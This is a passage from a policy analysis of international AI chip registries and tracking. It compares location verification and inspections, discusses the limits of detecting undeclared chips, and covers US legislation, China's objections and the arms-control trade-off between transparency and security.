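To choose between the two methods that passed, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would catch. Physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This result depends on the team's assumptions about costs and cheating, and running more scenarios can't correct an assumption that every scenario shares.

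The researchers are also cautious about even the better method. CSET warns that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It would probably give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling those costs would deter. If a chip turns up in the wrong place, someone still has to visit the site to investigate. The team therefore recommends combining pings with inspections, and wants a trusted third party to run the landmarks so that no company with a stake in the results does. Under its proposal for the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security would certify that third party.

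### When the owner's government is being checked

CSET studied smugglers, who have to hide from governments. Under an agreement between rival states, a government might hide chips itself, and it would have much greater means than a smuggler because it controls the borders and telephone networks, can order companies to cooperate, and can delay an inspector's visa. If a Malaysian reseller moves restricted chips, the Malaysian police can search its warehouse, but international inspectors would have only the access that the host government had agreed to.

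Brass and Aarne distinguish three kinds of adversary by how much they would spend and how much they mind getting caught. They place treaty verification and the most difficult smuggling cases in the hardest group, where adversaries have large resources and don't mind getting caught, so protections would have to be provably secure. They think combining pings with a registry would make large-scale deception impractical for most adversaries other than states, so this assessment doesn't cover the parties to an agreement between the United States and China.

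Location checks would also need to be more precise under an agreement that included China. An American export official wants to know whether a chip is outside China, and a circle several hundred kilometres wide can often settle that. Under such an agreement, chips could legitimately be in China, and inspectors would want to know whether a particular chip was in its declared building or in an undeclared one across town. Landmarks in neighbouring countries could not show this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) notes that a landmark very close to the chip can be much more precise. A round trip of 0.1 milliseconds limits the distance to 10 km. A landmark inside the data centre could do better still, though the chip's own processing time would add to the round trip and loosen the limit.

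China is unlikely to accept a landmark inside a data centre if Nvidia runs the server or the US Commerce Department certifies it. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an early version that timed replies to Nvidia's own servers, and reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked whether such features could act as backdoors. Nvidia denies it. Both sides would need to examine the equipment and then be sure that nobody had replaced it, so inspectors would still have to visit the site.

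In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. They think inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave, but remote checks would probably have to wait for chips that protect their keys better. They generally think access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. If they are right, CSET's ranking may not apply to a treaty, because pings cost little per detected chip only when the responses are reliable.

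The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) found that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, some of them with existing hardware. Other agreements would need major investment first. A count of declared chips is among the simpler things to verify, since inspectors don't need to know what the chips are computing.

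### Chips that nobody declared

The tools described so far check chips that are already in the registry. To test whether the registry is complete, inspectors have to look for chips that aren't in it, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail at this step. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that escaped monitoring. The third is the hardest because those chips could be almost anywhere. New chips come from only a handful of plants, and at a monitored site inspectors could, in the worst case, have the power cut off.

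Inspectors could use production records to estimate how many chips are missing from the registry. They would add up all the chips that manufacturers have made, subtract those destroyed, and compare the result with what members have declared. Epoch AI's count is a crude version of this, and leaves about 4.5 million of 20.2 million chips without a known owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of those, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, though knowing which company owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in.

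In such a balance, a 1% error in the world total is 202,000 chips, enough for twenty clusters of 10,000. Scrap adds to the uncertainty. If owners everywhere replaced chips at the 0.45% annual rate that the American research facility recorded, about 91,000 would leave service each year. That rate comes from barely a thousand chips, so the true figure could be quite different, but a government could explain away a sizeable gap as scrap unless inspectors had watched the destruction. States can't begin the balance for chips from Chinese factories until China opens its production records.

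Scher and Thiergart prefer following chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer who spreads training across many sites leaves no single large building to find. Their approach is to establish where the chips are at one moment, either through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the plants that make them, and then track them continuously. The first declaration is very important because a chip that a government omits from it won't show up as missing later, since there is no record of where it should be.

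### Why small sites are hard to find

Large data centres are difficult to hide because they have to get rid of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what an observer would see from outside data centres of different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: about 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
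| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Not very: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Not at all: 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

Satellite photographs work well for finding the largest data centres. One computer classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of other businesses use about as much power as a 0.1-megawatt data centre. In *Compute at Scale* (2023), Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than 0.1 megawatts, of which only 335 to 1,325 use more than 10.

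All this assumes that no government is hiding sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that outsiders can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They acknowledge that the 10,000 threshold for satellite detection comes from a single analysis of public data, that intelligence agencies may do considerably better, and that their paper doesn't model how the United States and China would check each other.

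The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s and the new American rule's limit of 758 are both far below what satellites can find. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container, so the million chips that might remain unaccounted for could in theory be spread across 10,000 containers. The containers would be awkward to use together, but each could do useful work by itself. Satellites could provide a reasonable check on the completeness of a registry with a threshold of 10,000 H100s. Below that threshold, states would depend mostly on documents and people.

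People may be the better source of information because they can reveal things that cameras can't, such as an order to leave a building off the declaration. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, but a small site has fewer employees who could talk.

Researchers recently found that a published AI model can contain clues about the chips used to train it. Before training, developers fill a model with random numbers, and the pattern of those numbers depends on how the chip divides the job among its processing units. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, have 132 of these units, while the newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained on banned Blackwell chips* (2026) reports that an independent group called UnemploymentLabs found traces of the Blackwell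 pattern in several published Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.1, and estimated how many chips the developers had used.

If a country had declared no Blackwell chips, a result like this would give inspectors good reason to ask questions. It couldn't prove the declaration false, because the method doesn't show where the chips were, and Chinese companies can rent them abroad. The method also works only on models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so a government that wanted to hide chips could avoid detection by not publishing them.

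### Baker's layers of checks

The most detailed design for checking that a registry is both accurate and complete is in an appendix to Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control. It is meant to show what states could do using methods with close nuclear precedents, and Baker stresses that it isn't a policy recommendation. Members would declare their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. They could keep chips only in factories, data centres, warehouses and approved destruction sites, or in transit between these for a limited time. A chip found anywhere else would be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove the owner's intent.

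One half of the design is meant to keep chips from reaching secret locations. Instruments on factory machines would record output, inspectors would look for undeclared machines and hidden rooms, and monitors at the gates would watch for unreported shipments. Records of material purchases provide a cross-check, since a plant that buys enough for 100,000 chips but reports making 80,000 may be underreporting. Cameras would accompany chips in transit. Random checks at data centres would reveal any chips that had been removed, and inspectors would watch old chips being destroyed.

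The other half is finding chips that have reached a secret location anyway. At declared data centres, inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms, compare some identifiers with the list, and check the rooms that supposedly contain none. They would also watch the exits so that nobody could move chips out during the visit. Elsewhere, governments would rely on satellites, sales records for data-centre equipment, and tips. If these pointed to an undeclared building, inspectors could visit it through a challenge inspection.

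Baker counts at least five layers of defence against any serious attempt to use many chips at undeclared locations, and three against tampering with chips at declared ones. He tentatively considers the system highly reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten are pessimistic about hidden chips, but much of the difference arises because they and Baker are considering different chips. Baker reasons that a chip at a secret location must either have come from secret production or have left a declared site, and he has checks for both. Chips that a government already owned and never declared fit neither case. They would bypass the factory monitors and the random checks, so detecting them would depend on satellites, purchase records, informants and challenge inspections.

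The problem of undeclared chips should shrink with time. These chips will wear out and fall behind newer models, and replacements would have to get past the factory checks. A registry that starts with a poor count of existing chips could therefore become more complete each year, provided that members actually monitor production and better algorithms don't make the old chips more useful in the meantime.

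The amount of inspection work depends heavily on the registry's size threshold. Baker compared the work with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates at the time put the number of large data centres at between 100 and 1,000, so inspectors could have visited each one several times a year with a similar effort. If the registry covered sites with as few as about 100 H100s, the number to inspect might be closer to Pilz and Heim's figure of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres. Visiting each of these once a year would take between three and ten times as many inspections as the IAEA carried out. Many of these data centres contain no AI chips, but inspectors might have to go inside to confirm this.

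## What do the United States, China and other states want from chip tracking?

Whether inspectors get into those buildings depends on what governments want from tracking chips. The United States is close to requiring companies to track the AI chips they export, to keep restricted chips out of China. China regards the effort as hostile. Other countries mostly want to keep receiving chips.

### The smuggling that Washington wants to stop

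The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have kept supplying them. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 into the country in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. That is only about 2% of Epoch AI's world total, but it equals about 40% of the 1.12 million chips Epoch attributes to China. The smuggling estimate and Epoch's figure for China may overlap, and they may not count the same kinds of chips.

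The estimate is very uncertain. US prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS, a Washington think tank, use statistical models to estimate the rest. Feldgoise, the CSET researcher, told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of the trade is hidden. For example, if the known schemes had moved 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 if 50% of the trade were hidden and a million if 90% were.

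Other published figures describe different goods, so they can't be added to this one. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports analysts' estimates that over a million Nvidia chips reached China through grey markets after October 2022, but Nvidia had deliberately weakened these models. CSIS also mentions an allegation that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. Tracking Nvidia's products would not have revealed such purchases, but TSMC's production records might have.

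Nvidia disputes the scale of chip diversion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any. By October 2026 the company was saying that the authorities and the media had found a negligible amount, tiny compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The newer statement is easier to defend, but it covers only detected diversion, which could also be small because smugglers are good at avoiding detection.

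The United States has meanwhile been willing to let China buy more chips than the smugglers are thought to have delivered. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to the internet company Tencent, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

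*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) argues that the United States has never settled whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its growth or shape the conditions under which it develops. The answer affects what kind of record it needs. To enforce a ban, officials only need to be alerted when a chip turns up in China. If they allow sales there on conditions, they need to know which Chinese company has each chip and who else is using it. The H200 licences require buyers to identify later users and keep out unauthorised remote customers, but Tang and Tran doubt that American officials could audit compliance inside China.

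### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for tracking is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, described its aim as tagging every chip that leaves the country "so we can tell what country it goes to".

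One of the bill's authors, the Republican representative Bill Huizenga, offered a detailed version to the House defence bill in June. Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would have to make sure that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism", which is any reliable way to tell whether someone has illegally diverted them. The Secretary could choose between several:

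- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- ping-based location verification

The requirements could vary by region and by company. For instance, the US Commerce Department could accept a statement from Microsoft about a data centre it runs in Malaysia but require location pings from a little-known cloud provider nearby.

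| Time after the bill becomes law | Commerce's task | Date if that happens on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations | September 2027 |
| One year | Issue the final rule and start requiring mechanisms | December 2027 |
| Two years | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed | December 2028 |
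| Up to two years after that assessment | Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses | December 2030 |

The original bill would have required the first mechanisms within 180 days. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) says she assumes industry pressure caused the delay. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, also notes that "periodic" audits needn't be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. Her objection seems right for audits on a fixed timetable, but Commerce could still require surprise visits when it writes the regulations.

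Huizenga's text would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, and to make anyone involved in designing, making, selling or shipping the chips supply the information. This is the most important part of the text for an international registry, since such a record would come close to a national registry of exported chips. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, partly because the data could later help to verify a treaty.

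The bill is not yet law, but its chances are good. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained it, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to include all three in the final defence package, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg. Her sources said the bills had changed little. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

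### Can companies do it, and will customers accept it?

The bill's sponsors said in 2025 that the technology already existed, but the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that it might not be feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's staff privately agreed with the sponsors. In an interview reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

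Nvidia's actions now support him. Under its new requirement for foreign neoclouds, Fleet Intelligence will verify the chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia announced this just before Huang faced Congress over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for smuggling. Nvidia had strong reasons to look cooperative that week, but it probably wouldn't have promised to verify location if its engineers thought that was impossible.

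The association, in opposing compulsory on-chip mechanisms, is also objecting to a stricter requirement than Huizenga's text contains. His version doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware, and a company could comply through audits. It would be harder to show that pings are secure against a skilled adversary, and neither Foster's anecdote nor Nvidia's announcement proves that they are.

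In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that a chip's location means little without context, because a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. He also warns that a tracking system could reveal sensitive sites to hackers, and that honest companies would bear most of the burden. His point about context is a good reason to record who rents the chips as well as where they are. It is a weaker reason not to track chips, because officials who don't know where a chip is can't find out who is using it either.

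Companies disagree about how foreign customers would react to compulsory tracking. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that it would discourage export deals and lose market share to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. But six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill, predicting faster export approvals and larger sales, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Both predictions could be right for different buyers. A Malaysian cloud company that can't get a licence without tracking might welcome it, while a government that is already free to buy might look for a supplier that doesn't report to Washington. Nvidia's new requirement will provide the first real evidence if the company publishes how many customers comply.

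### The November rule on overseas data centres

A Chinese company can rent a chip over the internet and train a model on it without the chip leaving its licensed location. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule meant to prevent this. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it supplies companies from China or other restricted countries with more than 12 million TPP.

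The rule also applies to chips installed long ago. If a foreign data centre later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get one. Those that miss the deadline face future export restrictions. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

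Companies selling the chips have to obtain evidence that the data centre checks who its customers are and who controls them. According to Holland & Knight, if the centre can't or won't provide enough information, officials will presume that the exporter knew about the restricted use. Holland & Knight also notes that the rule covers indirect customers, so a company in a third country that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese firm can count towards the limit too.

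This changes what Washington needs to know about chips abroad. A list of owners and addresses was enough to look for smuggled hardware, but officials now need to know who the customers are, which parent companies they belong to and how much computing power each one uses. These details would also be useful in an international registry, but they are the ones cloud companies and their tenants are most reluctant to share, and in this case they are being collected to exclude Chinese users.

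### Why China objects

In July 2025 China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, one of its chips for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors, and no kill switches that would let someone disable them remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that the tracking bill had fuelled the Chinese authorities' concerns. Also in July, the White House published an AI plan that called for exploring location features to ensure that advanced chips were not in "countries of concern".

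Transformer points out that timing a reply to a ping requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and there appears to be no public evidence that the H20 has either. Beijing has more reason to worry about what American law might require later. Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid the Secretary from requiring one, and the same list preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers. Foster has announced a stricter bill for 2027. According to Infobae, it would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. If an American agency could refuse to renew the licence, it would have something very much like a kill switch.

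China also has commercial reasons to publicly question the security of American chips. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has approved some imports only if the buyer also purchases Chinese chips, in a ratio described as "70:30", and has warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply. Warning about backdoors helps sell Huawei's products whether or not officials believe the warning, so the H20 dispute doesn't show how much of the security concern is sincere.

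The Chinese government's stated objection to American policy is broader. Beijing has repeatedly denounced the three chip bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Chinese officials are likely to see the bills as a single package that would both track chips and ban their sale, so they would have little reason to treat the tracking as neutral record-keeping.

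### Why neither side could use the other's list

Suppose Washington offered its record of exported chips as the basis for an international registry. Under Huizenga's text, the record would be lopsided.

| Chips | In the American record? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia chips that never leave the United States | No, the requirements don't apply to them |
| Nvidia chips exported to a Malaysian data centre | Yes |
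| H200s exported to a Chinese company under licence | Yes |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips in China | Perhaps, but at their last known address |
| Huawei chips made and used in China | No |

This would look like surveillance to Beijing. The Commerce Department would learn which Chinese companies used American chips, at home and abroad, and could use the information to refuse further licences or blacklist a supplier. Even if Washington shared all its records, China would learn nothing about the chips in American data centres, including the largest clusters, although those data centres hold much of the computing power it would want to know about.

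The record would be just as inadequate for Washington as a basis for an arms-control agreement. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s under the 2026 policy, more than twice as many as the comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Chinese factories could therefore be making hundreds of thousands of high-end chips a year, none of which would appear in the record. The missing share will grow if Beijing keeps steering companies towards Chinese suppliers.

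American tracking may speed up China's shift to its own chips. Tang and Tran argue that each extra layer of monitoring gives other countries a reason to rely on their own hardware, which shortens the period in which American companies have any influence over China's AI industry. Tracking Nvidia's chips more aggressively may therefore mean that Washington needs China's cooperation sooner to find out what chips China has.

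### The countries that make the chips and machines

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could supply records that no other country has, because their companies make the chips, the memory or the chipmaking machines. None of them appears to have taken a public position on an international chip registry, so their interests have to be inferred from what Washington is already asking of them.

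For the Netherlands and Japan, the immediate issue is the Match Act, which would press them to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools in China. Eastland reports that American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose the controls directly on foreign companies. An earlier version would have banned companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the latest text would allow it with American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. A chip registry would cost ASML much less than a sales ban, but the Dutch government might reasonably ask whether agreeing to a registry would lead to another request for restrictions.

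Taiwan has the most useful records because TSMC is based there. The November rule already makes chip factories and packaging companies more cautious about whose designs they handle. According to Holland & Knight, these companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the designer is approved or authorised. Designers from Taiwan can qualify as authorised, but those from Israel can't and need separate approval.

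Huizenga's text of the Chip Security Act, by contrast, puts the requirement to provide security mechanisms mainly on designers such as Nvidia and exempts companies that only manufacture chips. This suits TSMC, which would avoid a new duty to a foreign regulator. However, the optional American record would get factory data only if Commerce used its separate power to demand information from manufacturers. An international scheme would need Taiwan to agree to much more than this bill requires.

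### The countries that chips pass through

Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates buy chips for their own data centres, and American officials worry that Chinese users will obtain some of those chips or the computing power they supply. Singapore's authorities charged three men with fraud in 2025 in a case reportedly linked to chips smuggled to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

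Malaysia has tried to show that it can police the trade itself. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit American AI chips. The rule gives officials a record of chips that leave legally, but a smuggler wouldn't apply for a permit, and officials can't notice missing chips if they don't know how many came in. These gaps are presumably why the trade minister was still asking Washington for a list of buyers in December 2026, and why his government now plans to make data centres disclose their chips.

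The Bureau's new rule puts more pressure on these countries. Sales of advanced chips to Malaysia and Singapore, along with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, now need American licences unless the buyer qualifies for the monthly reporting exemption. Commerce also warns in the rule that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences include import restrictions and a lower status in the US export-control system, which would put a country's legal supply of chips at risk.

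The Emirates face a similar licence requirement, except for transactions between companies that Washington has approved in advance. Gulf investors have agreed large data-centre deals with American companies, and tracking is probably a minor burden for them if it keeps them supplied with chips. Huizenga's text adds an incentive to accept tracking, since Commerce would have to consider whether it could relax controls for countries that receive chips with security mechanisms.

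These governments therefore have an interest mainly in disclosure to Washington, which controls the supply. Joining a wider registry would benefit them less unless it replaced several national reporting systems with one. They might also have to reveal to China which of its companies rent from them, or to the United States which Chinese tenants they would like to keep. Some countries' laws require data to stay within their borders or protect its privacy, which could also make reporting difficult. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would have to be flexible in those countries.

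States with little computing power want access to more, which a registry doesn't provide. They would have few chips to declare, so joining would take little work, and the registry's totals might help them argue that a handful of countries own too much of the world's capacity. But they have reason to worry that the registry could be used to limit how many chips they can have. The AI Diffusion Rule, now rescinded, would have capped the number of chips that many countries could buy. These states are more likely to support a registry if it comes with a promise of access, which the countries and companies that own the chips would have to make.

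### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but there is no public sign that a chip registry is on the agenda. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. They didn't publicly define an incident or say what each side would have to tell the other.

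*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security before the summit. A chip registry would be much more demanding, because countries would have to disclose their computing capacity even when nothing had gone wrong. After the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

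The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also discussed chips in the interview, but as a matter of American policy. He said that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence and that the United States was restricting remote access. The Commerce Department had released its new rule on overseas data centres four days earlier.

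Neither the AI commitments from September nor Bessent's account of the November agreement includes counting chips, exchanging figures or inspecting data centres, though officials may have discussed chips privately or as part of trade talks. The two governments could raise the subject in the dialogue, but the United States would first have to accept that some information about chips could be useful for something other than export control.

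### Interests that meet and interests that don't

The easiest exchange of information would be between the United States and Malaysia, because they are not rivals. If Washington shared exporters' monthly reports, Malaysian officials could compare them with what data centres declare, and both governments would find missing chips sooner. They would still have to agree on how to protect commercial secrets.

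Washington and Beijing could also agree to ban kill switches. China objects to them, Nvidia says its chips have none, and Huizenga's text doesn't require them. A ban in a registry standard would turn these positions into a commitment, provided both sides could examine the hardware. Foster's plan for operating licences would make such a commitment much harder.

There is a commercial reason to register American and Chinese chips on equal terms. American companies fear that customers will switch to Chinese suppliers that don't track their chips. Huizenga's text addresses this by letting Commerce waive the requirements under certain conditions, which include a sufficient volume of untracked foreign chips. If Huawei's exports had to be in the same registry, Nvidia would lose less by complying, but Huawei would lose a selling point, so Beijing would want something in return.

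It isn't clear what the United States would offer in return for a complete declaration of China's chips. American policy is to limit China's computing power, and the declaration would show American officials how well the limits were working and where to tighten them. China might ask for figures on American data centres or for looser export controls, but the tracking bill doesn't cover chips in the United States, and Congress is moving towards stricter controls.

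If the estimates are right, an honest declaration by China would have to include hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, and their serial numbers could lead American prosecutors to the companies that sold them. China could protect its suppliers by leaving those chips out, which would make the registry false from the start. The United States could promise not to use the entries in court or in licensing decisions, but it would then have to give up some of the enforcement it wanted tracking for.

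## Why is it risky for rivals to declare their chips, and can the risk be reduced?

China's difficulty with its smuggled chips illustrates a common problem between rivals, which political scientists call the transparency-security trade-off. The facts that would prove a state's honesty are also useful to its enemies.

### Why states refuse inspections

Rivals could often save a great deal of money by agreeing to limit their arms, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Letting inspectors go anywhere could remove that fear, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because the inspectors would also see too much that the agreement doesn't cover.

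In this model, one state may secretly build weapons while the other watches and can respond with anything from sanctions to war. An agreement works only if monitoring is good enough to deter cheating but reveals so little that the watching state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned.

Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the condition for deterring a cheat is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

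Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects one that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the joint gain from the agreement and the most the watching state can offer as a reward for complying. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

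Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. The condition becomes 2 + 8τ ≥ 5, so monitoring must have at least a 37.5% chance of detecting the programme. If inspections could reach a 60% chance of detection before they revealed enough to make an attack or an arms build-up worthwhile, any level between 37.5% and 60% would support an agreement. If they could safely reach only 30%, no agreement would be possible.

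Coe and Vaynman find that without this upper limit, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. In an online appendix, they show that the main results also hold when both sides can arm, as the United States and China can. The model assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. Frequent false alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain, and a chip registry could raise them, because a late update can look like a diversion.

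Evidence of this risk comes from Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct UN inspectors. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that had hidden the weapons. That service also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide.

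Inspections can also expose weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because it didn't want France to find out that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could easily count from outside the shipyards. In the 1980s, American negotiators gave up their demand to inspect Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere" once they realised they couldn't accept the same inspections at home. They instead proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

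These cases show that the trade-off can block an agreement and that better-designed inspections can sometimes make one possible. They are weaker evidence of how often the trade-off is the main obstacle, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and the governments involved had other reasons to arm.

### Are chips more like warships or drones?

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones for 24 military technologies, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each one. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they learn more about other things during an inspection when the technology is widely used.

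| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrowly | Long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreements with few technical obstacles |
| Easy to tell apart | Widely | Warships, combat aircraft | Agreements that relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrowly | Production of nuclear material | Agreements with intrusive inspections |
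| Hard to tell apart | Widely | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. They suggest that governments try to regulate how states use such technologies instead of what they possess.

Their study excludes components such as microprocessors, so it doesn't establish whether AI chips fall in the dead zone. The difficulty of telling military computing from civilian seems to put them there, since a hospital and an intelligence agency can use the same H100 with no visible difference, but a registry avoids this problem by counting every chip regardless of its use. A registry of very large data centres may therefore have more in common with the warship treaties. The comparison weakens as the size threshold falls, because small sites are much easier to hide than battleships.

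A chip registry would also fail if states exempted military chips. Inspectors would then have to establish which chips were military, and a government could hide any number of others by claiming they were military too. So a complete count has to include the chips whose locations governments most want to keep secret.

### What a list would tell an adversary

A detailed registry would be valuable to a hostile government, and each part of an entry would be useful in a different way.

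| Part of the entry | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|
| Address | Plan a missile strike, sabotage or a cyberattack |
| Number and type of chips | Estimate how soon the country could train a new model, or spot a shortage |
| Network connections | Work out which sites could train a large model together |
| Suppliers and purchase dates | Choose which companies to sanction, or find a smuggling route |
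| Owners and tenants | Learn companies' plans, or which government agencies rent computing power |

Some of this information is already available. Harack and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an inspection does not harm a state's security if foreign intelligence agencies already know everything it would reveal. Declaring the addresses of the largest commercial data centres would probably add little risk, because satellites can find the buildings and companies often announce them. Small sites, military sites and lists of tenants are much more sensitive.

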